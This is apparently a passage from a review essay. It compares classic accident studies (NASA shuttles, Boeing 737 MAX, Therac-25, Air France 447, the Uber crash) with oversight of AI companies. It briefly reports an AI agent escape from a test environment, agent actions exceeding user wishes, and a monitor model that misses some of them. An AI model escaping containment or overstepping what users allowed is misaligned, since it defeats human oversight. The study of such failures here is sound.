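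The Challenger commission had asked for an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created an office, but safety staff at its centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that NASA's reforms also did not address the pressure from Congress and the White House, and that later budget cuts undid some of the improvements.

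The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that in 1999, four years before the accident, an independent team warned NASA in writing that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify greater risk. The team therefore did not rely on hindsight, but its warning was about how NASA reasoned, and nobody could have worked out from it which part would fail.

The resemblance between the Challenger and Columbia accidents is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Vaughan recalls in *NASA Revisited* that she joined the Columbia board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report, so the board's use of her theory did not independently confirm it. But Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, noticed "echoes" of Challenger, and NASA's own records document the foam decisions.

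NASA's engineers also estimated the shuttle's risk fairly accurately. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer, cites Feynman's finding that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The other 133 flights returned safely, so even a correct diagnosis of NASA's culture would have been a poor guide to the outcome of any single launch.

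### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's difficulties began when its rival Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, the A320neo. Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737, which was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. If the regulator approved the modified plane as a 737 variant, airlines would also avoid expensive simulator training for their pilots.

The engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recounts that MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations when the nose pitched steeply upward. Boeing then expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. Boeing assessed each change and found it acceptable. In October 2018 and March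 2019, bad readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and 346 people died in the crashes.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the safety analysis and certification on its behalf. A congressional investigation found that FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers when they raised concerns. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing cited the good record of a similar system on the KC-46 military tanker, although the two versions differed in important ways and pilots did not learn of the differences.

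The 737 MAX is a clear case of commercial pressure and weak oversight, but it fits the normalization of deviance less well. NASA's engineers saw damage recur on flight after flight and came to accept it. The MAX had carried passengers for less than eighteen months before the first crash, so a known fault had little time to become familiar in service. Most of the gradual change happened during design.

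### What researchers see in AI companies

Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from Challenger, the 737 MAX and Three Mile Island, and attribute the last of these accidents to informal workarounds as well as complexity. One mechanism is production pressure, which leads staff to treat safety work as a source of delay, until those who want to wait have to justify themselves. Barkett and colleagues see this pressure in the competition between the leading AI companies and between the United States and China. The comparison with NASA, where the burden of proof was reversed in this way, is the most interesting part of their claim, but the evidence for it is thin. Three of the four works they cite date from 2018 or earlier, before today's chatbots existed, and a researcher would need records of actual release decisions to show that the same reversal happens at AI companies.

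False assurance from prior success means taking the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no obvious harm after release, a company may conclude that the model and the tests were good, and then judge a more capable model by the same standard. Barkett and colleagues cite the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment as a sign that the danger is real. They also apply Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy to AI companies, where safety researchers, product teams and executives work separately and a worrying test result may not reach anyone who can delay a release.

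The remaining mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. AI companies write, carry out and enforce most of their own safety policies, similar to how Boeing certified much of its own aircraft, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology best. But "erosion" implies that strong oversight once existed, and Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic. The problem is closer to a missing regulator than a weakened one.

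Kroll and colleagues name six "unlearned lessons", which overlap with these mechanisms but cover more ground.

| Lesson | Example from the past | What Kroll and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | At NASA, different teams held separate pieces of knowledge about safe temperatures | Companies treat good benchmark scores as evidence of safety |
| Bad incentives | Boeing put business goals ahead of safety work on the 737 MAX | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a product |
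| Permanent rush | Officials delayed the Chernobyl test into the night so that factories could meet their quotas | Executives talk of an "AI race" and sell trial versions that customers come to depend on |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff changed their model's assumptions after it revealed a weakness | Companies sideline research on harm or pass it to lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | At Chernobyl, parts that worked as intended combined to cause an accident | Companies rely on filters and certified models without checking the whole system |
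| Kicking the can | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber self-driving car killed a cyclist | Companies hand responsibility to users and human reviewers |

The list is useful for deciding what to ask about a company, but it is too flexible to be a strict test. Kroll and colleagues use Chernobyl as an example of three different lessons, including "kicking the can". They also write that investigators found no departure from procedure by the operators there, but in 1992 INSAG still faulted the operators for leaving too few control rods in the core.

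Supporters of this view also disagree about what pressure does to people. The engineers in Vaughan's account sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe. Kroll and colleagues give more examples of people who hid or ignored bad news. They cite the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the company disregarded its own research on Instagram and teenage girls' mental health. The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Protecting whistleblowers helps when someone knows of a danger and is afraid to report it, but it helps much less when everyone has agreed, after a proper review, that there is no danger.

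The broadest survey of the evidence from other industries is a 2023 systematic review by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues in the *Journal of Safety Research*, which covered 33 studies of oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues report that the reviewers found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in all five industries. NASA is therefore unlikely to be a special case. But the review covered research that applied the concept, and researchers who apply a concept tend to find examples of it. We also can't use these studies, or Turner's inquiry reports, to work out how often organisations drift in this way and come to no harm.

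### Hazards that people already knew about

Perrow emphasised combinations of failures that nobody could foresee. Kroll and colleagues call it a misconception that disasters generally arise this way, and argue that people usually knew of the hazards but failed to act for social, political or economic reasons. In 1977, nine years before the Challenger disaster, a NASA technician wrote that leaving the booster joint's design unchanged was "unacceptable".

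If Kroll and colleagues are right, prediction should be easier than Perrow thought, because an investigator can ask staff what already worries them. But staff in a large organisation worry about many things. NASA had put more than 700 shuttle parts in the same category of possible catastrophe as the boosters, and after the accident it was easy to see which one had deserved more attention. Vaughan's position is closer to Perrow's than Kroll and colleagues' summary suggests. Everyone involved knew that the rings were eroding, but they did not know that the erosion would destroy a shuttle, and Vaughan thinks the same mistake could happen in an organisation working under the best conditions.

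The two views still recommend different things. Perrow wanted to give up some technologies because he thought better management could not make them safe enough. Researchers who blame organisational pressure usually want to change who pays the safety staff, who can stop a launch and how bad news is reported. They accept that technical complexity matters but expect an organisation's response to warnings to make a large difference.

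### Organisations with good safety records

Partly in response to Perrow's work, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids whose staff ran hazardous technology with very few serious accidents. The researchers called these high-reliability organisations.

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises five habits from this research. Staff study every failure and near miss, and they treat a long period without problems as a reason to look harder. They seek out people with different training and challenge each other's explanations. A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing. Teams practise improvising together. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of problems spread widely instead of going up a single chain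 of command.

NASA did nearly the opposite on the first and last of these. It took comfort from the 87 missions it flew after Challenger without a major accident, and it stopped engineers from requesting photographs outside the proper channels. The research also offers an answer to Perrow's claim that no organisation can combine central control with local freedom. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board describes the ability to switch between the two as the hallmark of a high-reliability organisation.

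Dietterich, a computer scientist, argues that people should not deploy AI where the organisation using it cannot be highly reliable itself. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but the system also gave 2,451 false alarms, 91 per cent of all its alarms. Dietterich thinks a force could cope with this if officers checked every alarm carefully. The same software could be much more dangerous in a body camera, because an officer facing someone who may be armed would have no time to check.

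He also wants AI systems to monitor their own behaviour for anomalies and the people around them for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations. This proposal is harder to accept because it would add a monitor that could itself be wrong, which is the kind of safeguard Perrow distrusted. Staff might also learn to ignore it if it raised too many alarms.

Software companies already have a version of these practices. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, which Google engineers set out in a well-known textbook. Managers agree in advance how much downtime a service may have, and once engineers have used up that allowance, they can delay new features. Executives can override the limit, but the process is deliberately difficult. Kroll and colleagues think the system works because leaders commit themselves before the pressure arrives. They also recognise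 that companies have a reason to keep the promise, because they lose money when their services go down. A company may not lose money when its AI harms somebody else, and in such cases Kroll and colleagues expect that regulators or others outside the company will have to enforce the limit.

The United States Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which checks the hulls of submarines, is another hopeful example. According to *Reflections on safety*, the Navy has not lost a certified submarine since the programme began in 1963. It did lose the USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had left uncertified because of schedule pressure. One loss is limited evidence, and researchers chose most high-reliability organisations because of their good records, just as others chose Challenger because of its bad outcome. Vaughan (2024) has since studied air traffic control, a mostly successful system.

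### What the public record of AI companies shows

To show that an AI company had normalized a danger, a researcher would want to find a model behaviour that staff first recorded as a warning, the analysis in which they decided to accept it, and later releases that relied on that decision. Vaughan could do this for the booster joints because a presidential commission had forced NASA to hand over its documents, but the public evidence about AI companies is much less direct.

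Some of the evidence comes from former employees of AI companies. Barkett and colleagues point to Jan Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who left OpenAI and criticised it publicly in 2024. Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Barkett and colleagues find that several former employees describe standards slipping as one release after another passed without visible harm, which is close to what Vaughan found at NASA.

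These accounts deserve weight because several people were worse off for giving them. But they come from the employees most likely to be unhappy, and relying on them alone would risk a mistake like the Challenger commission's. It heard only from engineers who had opposed the launch, and came away with too simple a picture. These employees also dissented openly, whereas at NASA the engineers who worried about the O-rings kept approving flights until the night before the launch.

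Barkett and colleagues acknowledge evidence on the other side. The leading AI companies employ substantial safety teams, and several prominently warn the public about the risks of their own technology. Barkett and colleagues think people working on AI safety are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage.

Proponents of this view reply that awareness does not prevent normalization while the organisational structures that produce it stay in place, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify. The loss of the shuttle Columbia is some evidence for it, since NASA had the official report on Challenger and still came to accept damage from foam. A safety team at an AI company may likewise understand a danger well but have no say over the release date.

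Outsiders could judge a company better if they did not depend on what it chose to publish. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, take no money from the companies they evaluate, and can publish what they find. They point to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents independently of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Such evaluators would weaken structural secrecy because they could see what a company's own summaries leave out.

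Publishing a warning does not stop a release, though it may embarrass a company into waiting. Barkett and colleagues also want each company's safety staff to have the authority to halt a release without being overruled by managers under pressure to ship. In 2002, a task force similarly proposed to NASA that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" for each launch, so that no shuttle could fly without its consent. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought this scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a flight.

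### Whether safety policies follow evidence or competitors

Barkett and colleagues admit that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". One would expect departures and policy changes from a company drifting towards failure, but also from one that is learning as it goes. To tell the two apart, they propose examining how leading AI companies revise their published policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards each one requires. A company that is learning would revise its policy in response to new information about safety, and its thresholds would become more precise or stricter. A company that is normalising danger would revise its policy in response to competitors' moves, make the language more permissive, and entrench clauses that let it respond to rivals.

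Barkett and colleagues have not run this test, but two well-known revisions are examples of the evidence it would use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must announce the adjustment. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped an earlier commitment to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. The same version introduced regular risk reports.

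Under Barkett and colleagues' criteria, the clause about competitors and the weaker commitment to pause count as signs of normalization, and the risk reports count as signs of learning. Two revisions are far too few to settle the matter, and these are among those that attracted the most attention. A proper test would cover every revision by every leading company.

Researchers would also have to show that revisions follow rivals' launches more closely than chance would produce, because the leading companies release models so often that almost any revision will come within a few weeks of a rival's launch. A launch can also provide real information about safety, since one company's restraint may prevent less harm once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere. Researchers could leave less room for interpretation by having people classify each change as stricter or looser before they learn its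 date, and by checking whether the company gave a reason that outsiders could verify.

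## The view that failure gathers where people and software share control

Vaughan and those who followed her studied how organisations handle warnings. Other researchers study how an operator and a computer program run a machine together. The machines they study are the closest precedent for AI systems, because the program makes most of the decisions and the designers rely on the operator to catch the bad ones.

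### The Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a Canadian government-owned company, began selling the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine in late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

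The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with an electron beam and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam about a hundred times stronger at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. The great danger was that the beam would fire at full strength with the turntable in the wrong position. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical locks prevented this. AECL left many of these interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. Its 1983 safety analysis did not cover programming errors and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no explanation of the figure.

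The machine stopped often. The screen might show only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. After most stops, the operator could continue by pressing P for "proceed". A therapist at one clinic said that on some days there were about 40 dose-rate faults. One operator testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her instructors had told her about so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

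In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to proceed each time it stopped, four times in all. A technician from AECL, the manufacturer, later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, when a normal treatment is about 200. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch on the turntable, so it redesigned that part and told hospitals that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude". Canadian regulators asked AECL to make dose faults end the treatment, but AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three.

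Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported an odd striped burn in January 1986. AECL replied that the Therac-25 could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital's physicist later wrote that the claim about five orders of magnitude had helped convince the staff.

Two months later, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine showed that it was ready, then stopped with "Malfunction 54". The display showed a dose of 6 units instead of the 202 she had requested, so she pressed P to continue treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock from the first dose and was getting up from the table when the second hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He died five months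 later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and said that it could not overdose anyone. The hospital began using it again on 7 April. On 11 April, the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal dose.

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator until they could produce the fault at will. The fault depended on typing speed. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets. If the operator corrected the treatment mode during that time, one part of the program moved the turntable into position for electrons while another kept the beam settings for X-rays. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type faster.

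The Therac-20 had the same error in its software. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began practising on one, and after the Tyler accidents a physicist there traced this to the students' unusual edits on the screen. Nobody was hurt, because separate circuits kept the beam off. Accident research seldom offers such a good comparison, in which two machines had the same programming error and only the one that no longer had hardware protection killed people. Leveson and Turner conclude that hunting for individual bugs is the wrong way to make such a machine safe. AECL had already fixed several faults when another overdose occurred at Yakima in January 1987.

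The Therac-25 fits the shared-control view less well than its reputation suggests. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue". The first dose at Tyler took less than a second, so a more alert operator could have spared the patient only the second one, and her display reported too little radiation. The operators' habit of pressing P made things worse, but AECL had given them no way to prevent the accident. Engineers have not gone back to the older design. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years later, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

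### Two attempts to count

The Therac-25 accidents are also unusual among computer-related accidents because coding errors played a large part in them. In *Computer-related accidental death*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1994) looked for accidental deaths up to the end of 1992 in which a computer had played a causal part. He started from reports that the computer scientist Peter Neumann had been collecting from the press and from engineers, then added other sources. He found about 1,100 deaths and attributed roughly 4 per cent to physical causes such as electromagnetic interference, 3 per cent to software errors, and more than 90 per cent to the way people and computers interacted.

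In *Out of control* (2003), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined incidents involving industrial control systems to identify the stage of a system's life at which the main error entered. The analysis dates from the first edition in 1995. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the results for 34 incidents.

| Stage at which the main error entered | Share of incidents |
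|---|---|
| Specification (deciding what the system must do) | 44% |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

An airliner's landing at Warsaw in 1993 illustrates a specification error. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* (Jackson, 2009) describes an interlock on the Airbus A320 that kept pilots from using reverse thrust in the air. The designers took turning wheels as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. On the wet runway, the aircraft skidded without its wheels turning, and the software blocked reverse thrust until the aircraft ran off the end. The software met its specification, so checking the code against that specification would not have revealed the error.

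In other accidents, a poor specification and a human action combine. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a soldier in Afghanistan who entered the coordinates for an air strike into a satellite receiver, replaced its low battery and pressed "Fire". The receiver had reset the coordinates to its own position after the battery change, and three soldiers reportedly died. Investigators could classify this as a mistake in use, because the soldier did not recheck the coordinates, or as a mistake in specification, because nobody had required the receiver to reject its own location as a target.

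This ambiguity explains much of the apparent difference between the two counts. MacKenzie sorted deaths by type of cause, while HSE sorted incidents by the stage at which the error occurred. A confusing display would probably go under human-computer interaction in his scheme and under specification or design in HSE's, so HSE's 15 per cent for operation and maintenance does not contradict his 90 per cent. Programmers' mistakes, which most people think of first when they hear of a computer failure, account for a small share in both schemes.

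The exact percentages are less reliable. MacKenzie counted deaths, so a few large accidents dominate his total. The American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew misread information from their computerised combat system, and the 290 people killed make up about a quarter of the deaths he counted. Most of the deaths he attributed to software come from one night in 1991, when a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers in Saudi Arabia. HSE chose incidents for its guide that would teach engineers to avoid obvious defects, so they are a poor sample of failures in general. Bugs are also easy to miss, because a crashed program leaves no broken part behind and often only the manufacturer knows enough to find the fault. Jackson points out that no American agency was responsible for recording software-related deaths.

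Even if bugs caused several times as many deaths as MacKenzie found, they would still account for a minority of the deaths. Specification errors could well cause a larger share of failures in AI systems, because developers often turn to machine learning when they cannot write down what they want. They instead choose examples or a score for the model to learn from, and a bad choice, such as using past spending to measure illness, does not show up as a fault in any line of code.

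### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often keep a person in reserve to try to cover such gaps. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this works badly. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, but then leave people the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. The most important of these is taking over when the automation fails.

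Automation damages the abilities that operators need to supervise it and take over from it. People lose manual skills they do not practise. An operator who takes over suddenly also has to work out what state the plant is in, perhaps within minutes, whereas someone who had been controlling it all day would already know. While the automation is running, the operator has to watch a process in which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot do this effectively for more than about half an hour. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman likewise lists staying continually alert among the things people do badly.

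Operators usually have to take over when something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than before but have had less practice. A good automatic controller can make this harder by compensating for a growing fault until the controller reaches its limits, leaving the operator with a problem that is already serious. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the largest spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act. She suggested regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators, though she recognised that simulators can't reproduce faults nobody has foreseen.

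### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the next few minutes in its 2012 final report. The speed readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode with less protection against stalling, which is when the wings lose lift. The captain was resting. One of the two co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Correct airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

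Much of this matches Bainbridge's account. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. They took over with no warning and had to work out what was wrong while already flying badly.

The stall warning also misled the crew. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, because the measured speed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed reading became valid and the warning started again. Practice would have helped the crew, but the designers had also failed to allow for an aircraft flying that slowly.

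The BEA examined more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar Airbus aircraft had lost their airspeed readings. The crew kept control in all of them, even though their skills had presumably weakened in the same way. Bainbridge's mechanism helps explain why a takeover can go wrong, but it did not make a loss of control likely.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would move into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians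 away from a crossing. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making the car brake hard. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

So nearly everything depended on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. She looked up roughly a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers, and inadequate measures against "automation complacency", the tendency to stop checking a system that usually works. A few months before the crash, Uber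 had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

The Tempe crash bears on the other half of Bainbridge's argument, about attention. Vasquez only had to brake or steer, so she did not need the skills that the Air France pilots lacked. Her case is weaker evidence than people sometimes suggest, because watching a programme at work is more than letting one's mind wander. But a company that asks one person to sit through hours of uneventful driving every night, and rarely checks on her, should expect some of its drivers to reach for a phone.

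### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the operator nearest to it can take the blame for an outcome over which they had limited control. She named the pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it. Three Mile Island and Air France 447 were two of her main examples.

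The legal outcome at Tempe fits this view quite well. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. A case from Panama fits even better, because the operators there had less chance to prevent the harm. The National Research Council reports that radiotherapy patients received overdoses in 2001 after therapists entered data in a way that the software should have rejected but accepted without warning. The therapists later stood trial for criminal negligence.

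Elish's concept is about how people assign blame after an accident. It does not show that the operator was blameless, and a company could misuse it to excuse real carelessness. But blame also affects safety, because a company that can blame a distracted driver has less reason to change its software. Kroll and colleagues warn that AI companies hand responsibility to users, for example by relying on them to monitor a model after release.

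### Whether Bainbridge predicted these crashes

Bainbridge published her paper 26 years before Air France 447 and 35 years before the death in Tempe. Driverless cars were then at most a research project, and she wrote mostly about a different technology. The mechanism she described was specific enough that experience could have disproved it. People might have been able to watch a quiet system for hours without trouble, or pilots might have kept their manual skills without using them. An Uber manager who had read her paper in 2017 would have had a good reason to keep the second person in the car. By the standard for predicting how a system will fail, her paper is one of the better examples in the literature on failure patterns.

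The two crashes are much weaker evidence of how often such failures happen. Writers who cite them in support of Bainbridge picked them because they fit, and flying became far safer during the same decades in which airlines automated their cockpits. This does not refute Bainbridge, who never claimed that automation makes accidents more common overall. The National Research Council says that automation tends to make failures rarer and more severe, which fits both the crashes and the improved safety record. To test Bainbridge's claim properly, a researcher would have to count the takeovers that went well, and hardly anyone records those.

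Warnings like hers can also change the outcome. MacKenzie called these self-negating prophecies, because people who believe that computers are dangerous may make them safer, while confidence in their safety may have the opposite effect. If airlines responded to Bainbridge by training their pilots better and accidents fell, she would look mistaken. Her argument is also limited to systems whose designers keep a person as a backup. Some robotaxis now have no safety driver whose attention can lapse, though remote staff may have a similar problem.

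### People who check AI

Since 2025, researchers have been able to look for these effects among people who work with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing Bainbridge's claim about skill. It compares examinations by experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel, counting only examinations done without the software. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. Three months is also a surprisingly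 short time to lose a skill, and the doctors may just have been looking less carefully.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors notice bad advice from a chatbot. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with a chatbot's advice. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73 per cent, while those who received sound advice scored about 85 per cent. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 23 percentage points. This suggests that the doctors caught some of the errors but missed others. The trial was small, and doctors working on written cases can't see whether a patient fails to improve.

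Coding agents ask for approval much more often than a diagnostic tool gives advice. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its agent Claude Code approved 93 per cent of its permission requests. The company described the risk as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The figure recalls the Therac-25 operators and their P key, but it cannot show carelessness by itself. If 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, a careful user would approve that same share. Judging how careful users were requires knowing how many of the harmful requests they approved, which cannot be worked out from the overall rate.

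Anthropic's remedy was a second model that screens the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so that users have to approve fewer of them. In the company's own test, this model missed 17 per cent of a small set of real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. That is an improvement only if a tired person would have missed more.

Experienced users of AI agents seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

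This may be a sensible use of their time, since a programmer can often read the finished change and undo it, which the Air France pilots could not. But it is also the monitoring role that Bainbridge thought people perform badly, and it should get harder as agents make fewer mistakes and work longer between them. Airport security managers measure this kind of attention by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage and recording how many the screeners catch. A company could do the same by planting requests that should be refused among those its agents make, as long as approving one had no effect.

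## The view that the patterns come from hindsight

Perrow and Vaughan disagreed about why systems fail, but both worked backwards from known accidents. Critics argue that people who use this method will find patterns whether or not the patterns mean anything. Knowing the outcome changes which facts seem important, and investigators tend to find the causes their theories lead them to look for. Few people collect the same facts about systems that stayed safe.

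### What knowing the outcome does to a reader

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 study, later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. They then estimated the chance of each of four outcomes. Some students read only the passage. The others were split into four groups and also told that one of the outcomes had really happened, which was false for three of the groups.

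In one group of students, those who read only the passage gave the British a 34 per cent chance of victory, while those who also read that the British had won gave them 57 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimated chance of a Gurkha victory from 21 per cent to 38. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one the students who had read of an outcome thought it more likely. Their estimates were 10.8 percentage points higher on average, which roughly doubled the odds. Reports of unlikely outcomes changed the students' odds most, and disasters are usually unlikely.

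The students also rated how much each fact in the passage had mattered, on a seven-point scale. The fact that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses got an average rating of 5.8 from students who believed the British had won and 4.1 from students who believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator who picks out the important warnings in an accident file is making the same kind of judgement. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote about the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear."

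Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. When Fischhoff told a second set of students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, knowing the outcome still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. A third set guessed how students who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. In a related study, people predicted what would happen on President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Recalling their predictions months later, they overestimated the chances they had given to events they thought had occurred.

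FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the 1975 experiments and two failures. In the successful one, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 participants and found a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. Researchers have also found hindsight bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, though its size may depend on the task.

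Hindsight bias mainly affects judgements about how obvious a danger was. The reports of damaged O-rings in NASA's 1985 files were written before the Challenger accident, so the bias does little to undermine Vaughan's use of such documents to show what engineers saw and wrote. It can still distort a later reader's judgement about which of the many worries in those files deserved attention.

### Finding what the manual asks for

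Investigators also start with assumptions about how accidents happen. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) studied eight accident investigation manuals. All eight treated an accident as the result of several chains of causes coming together, and they generally directed investigators to look at people, technology, organisation and information. The causes that investigators found reflected these assumptions, and organisations then typically tried to fix those causes. If a manual has a heading for "safety culture" but no place for commercial pressure, investigators who use it will probably report something about the first and leave out the second.

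Three Mile Island shows that one accident can fit several explanations. Perrow used it as his main example of complexity and tight coupling, and Barkett and colleagues use it to illustrate information that never reached the people who could act on it. *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (Chernov, 2015) includes it among cases in which people concealed or distorted what they knew about a risk. *Navigating AI Compliance* (Tkeshelashvili and Saade, 2024) classes it as both a procedural failure, in which training and procedures do not match an organisation's policies, and a performance failure, in which a person or an automated system does not do what it should.

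These accounts may all be true, since a large accident has many causes. But if four theories can each explain the same accident, that accident is weak evidence for any one of them. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011) similarly complain that in safety research, a major accident seems at first to prove the accepted ideas wrong, until somebody explains it in hindsight as an example of them.

### Why a pattern in 90 per cent of disasters may predict little

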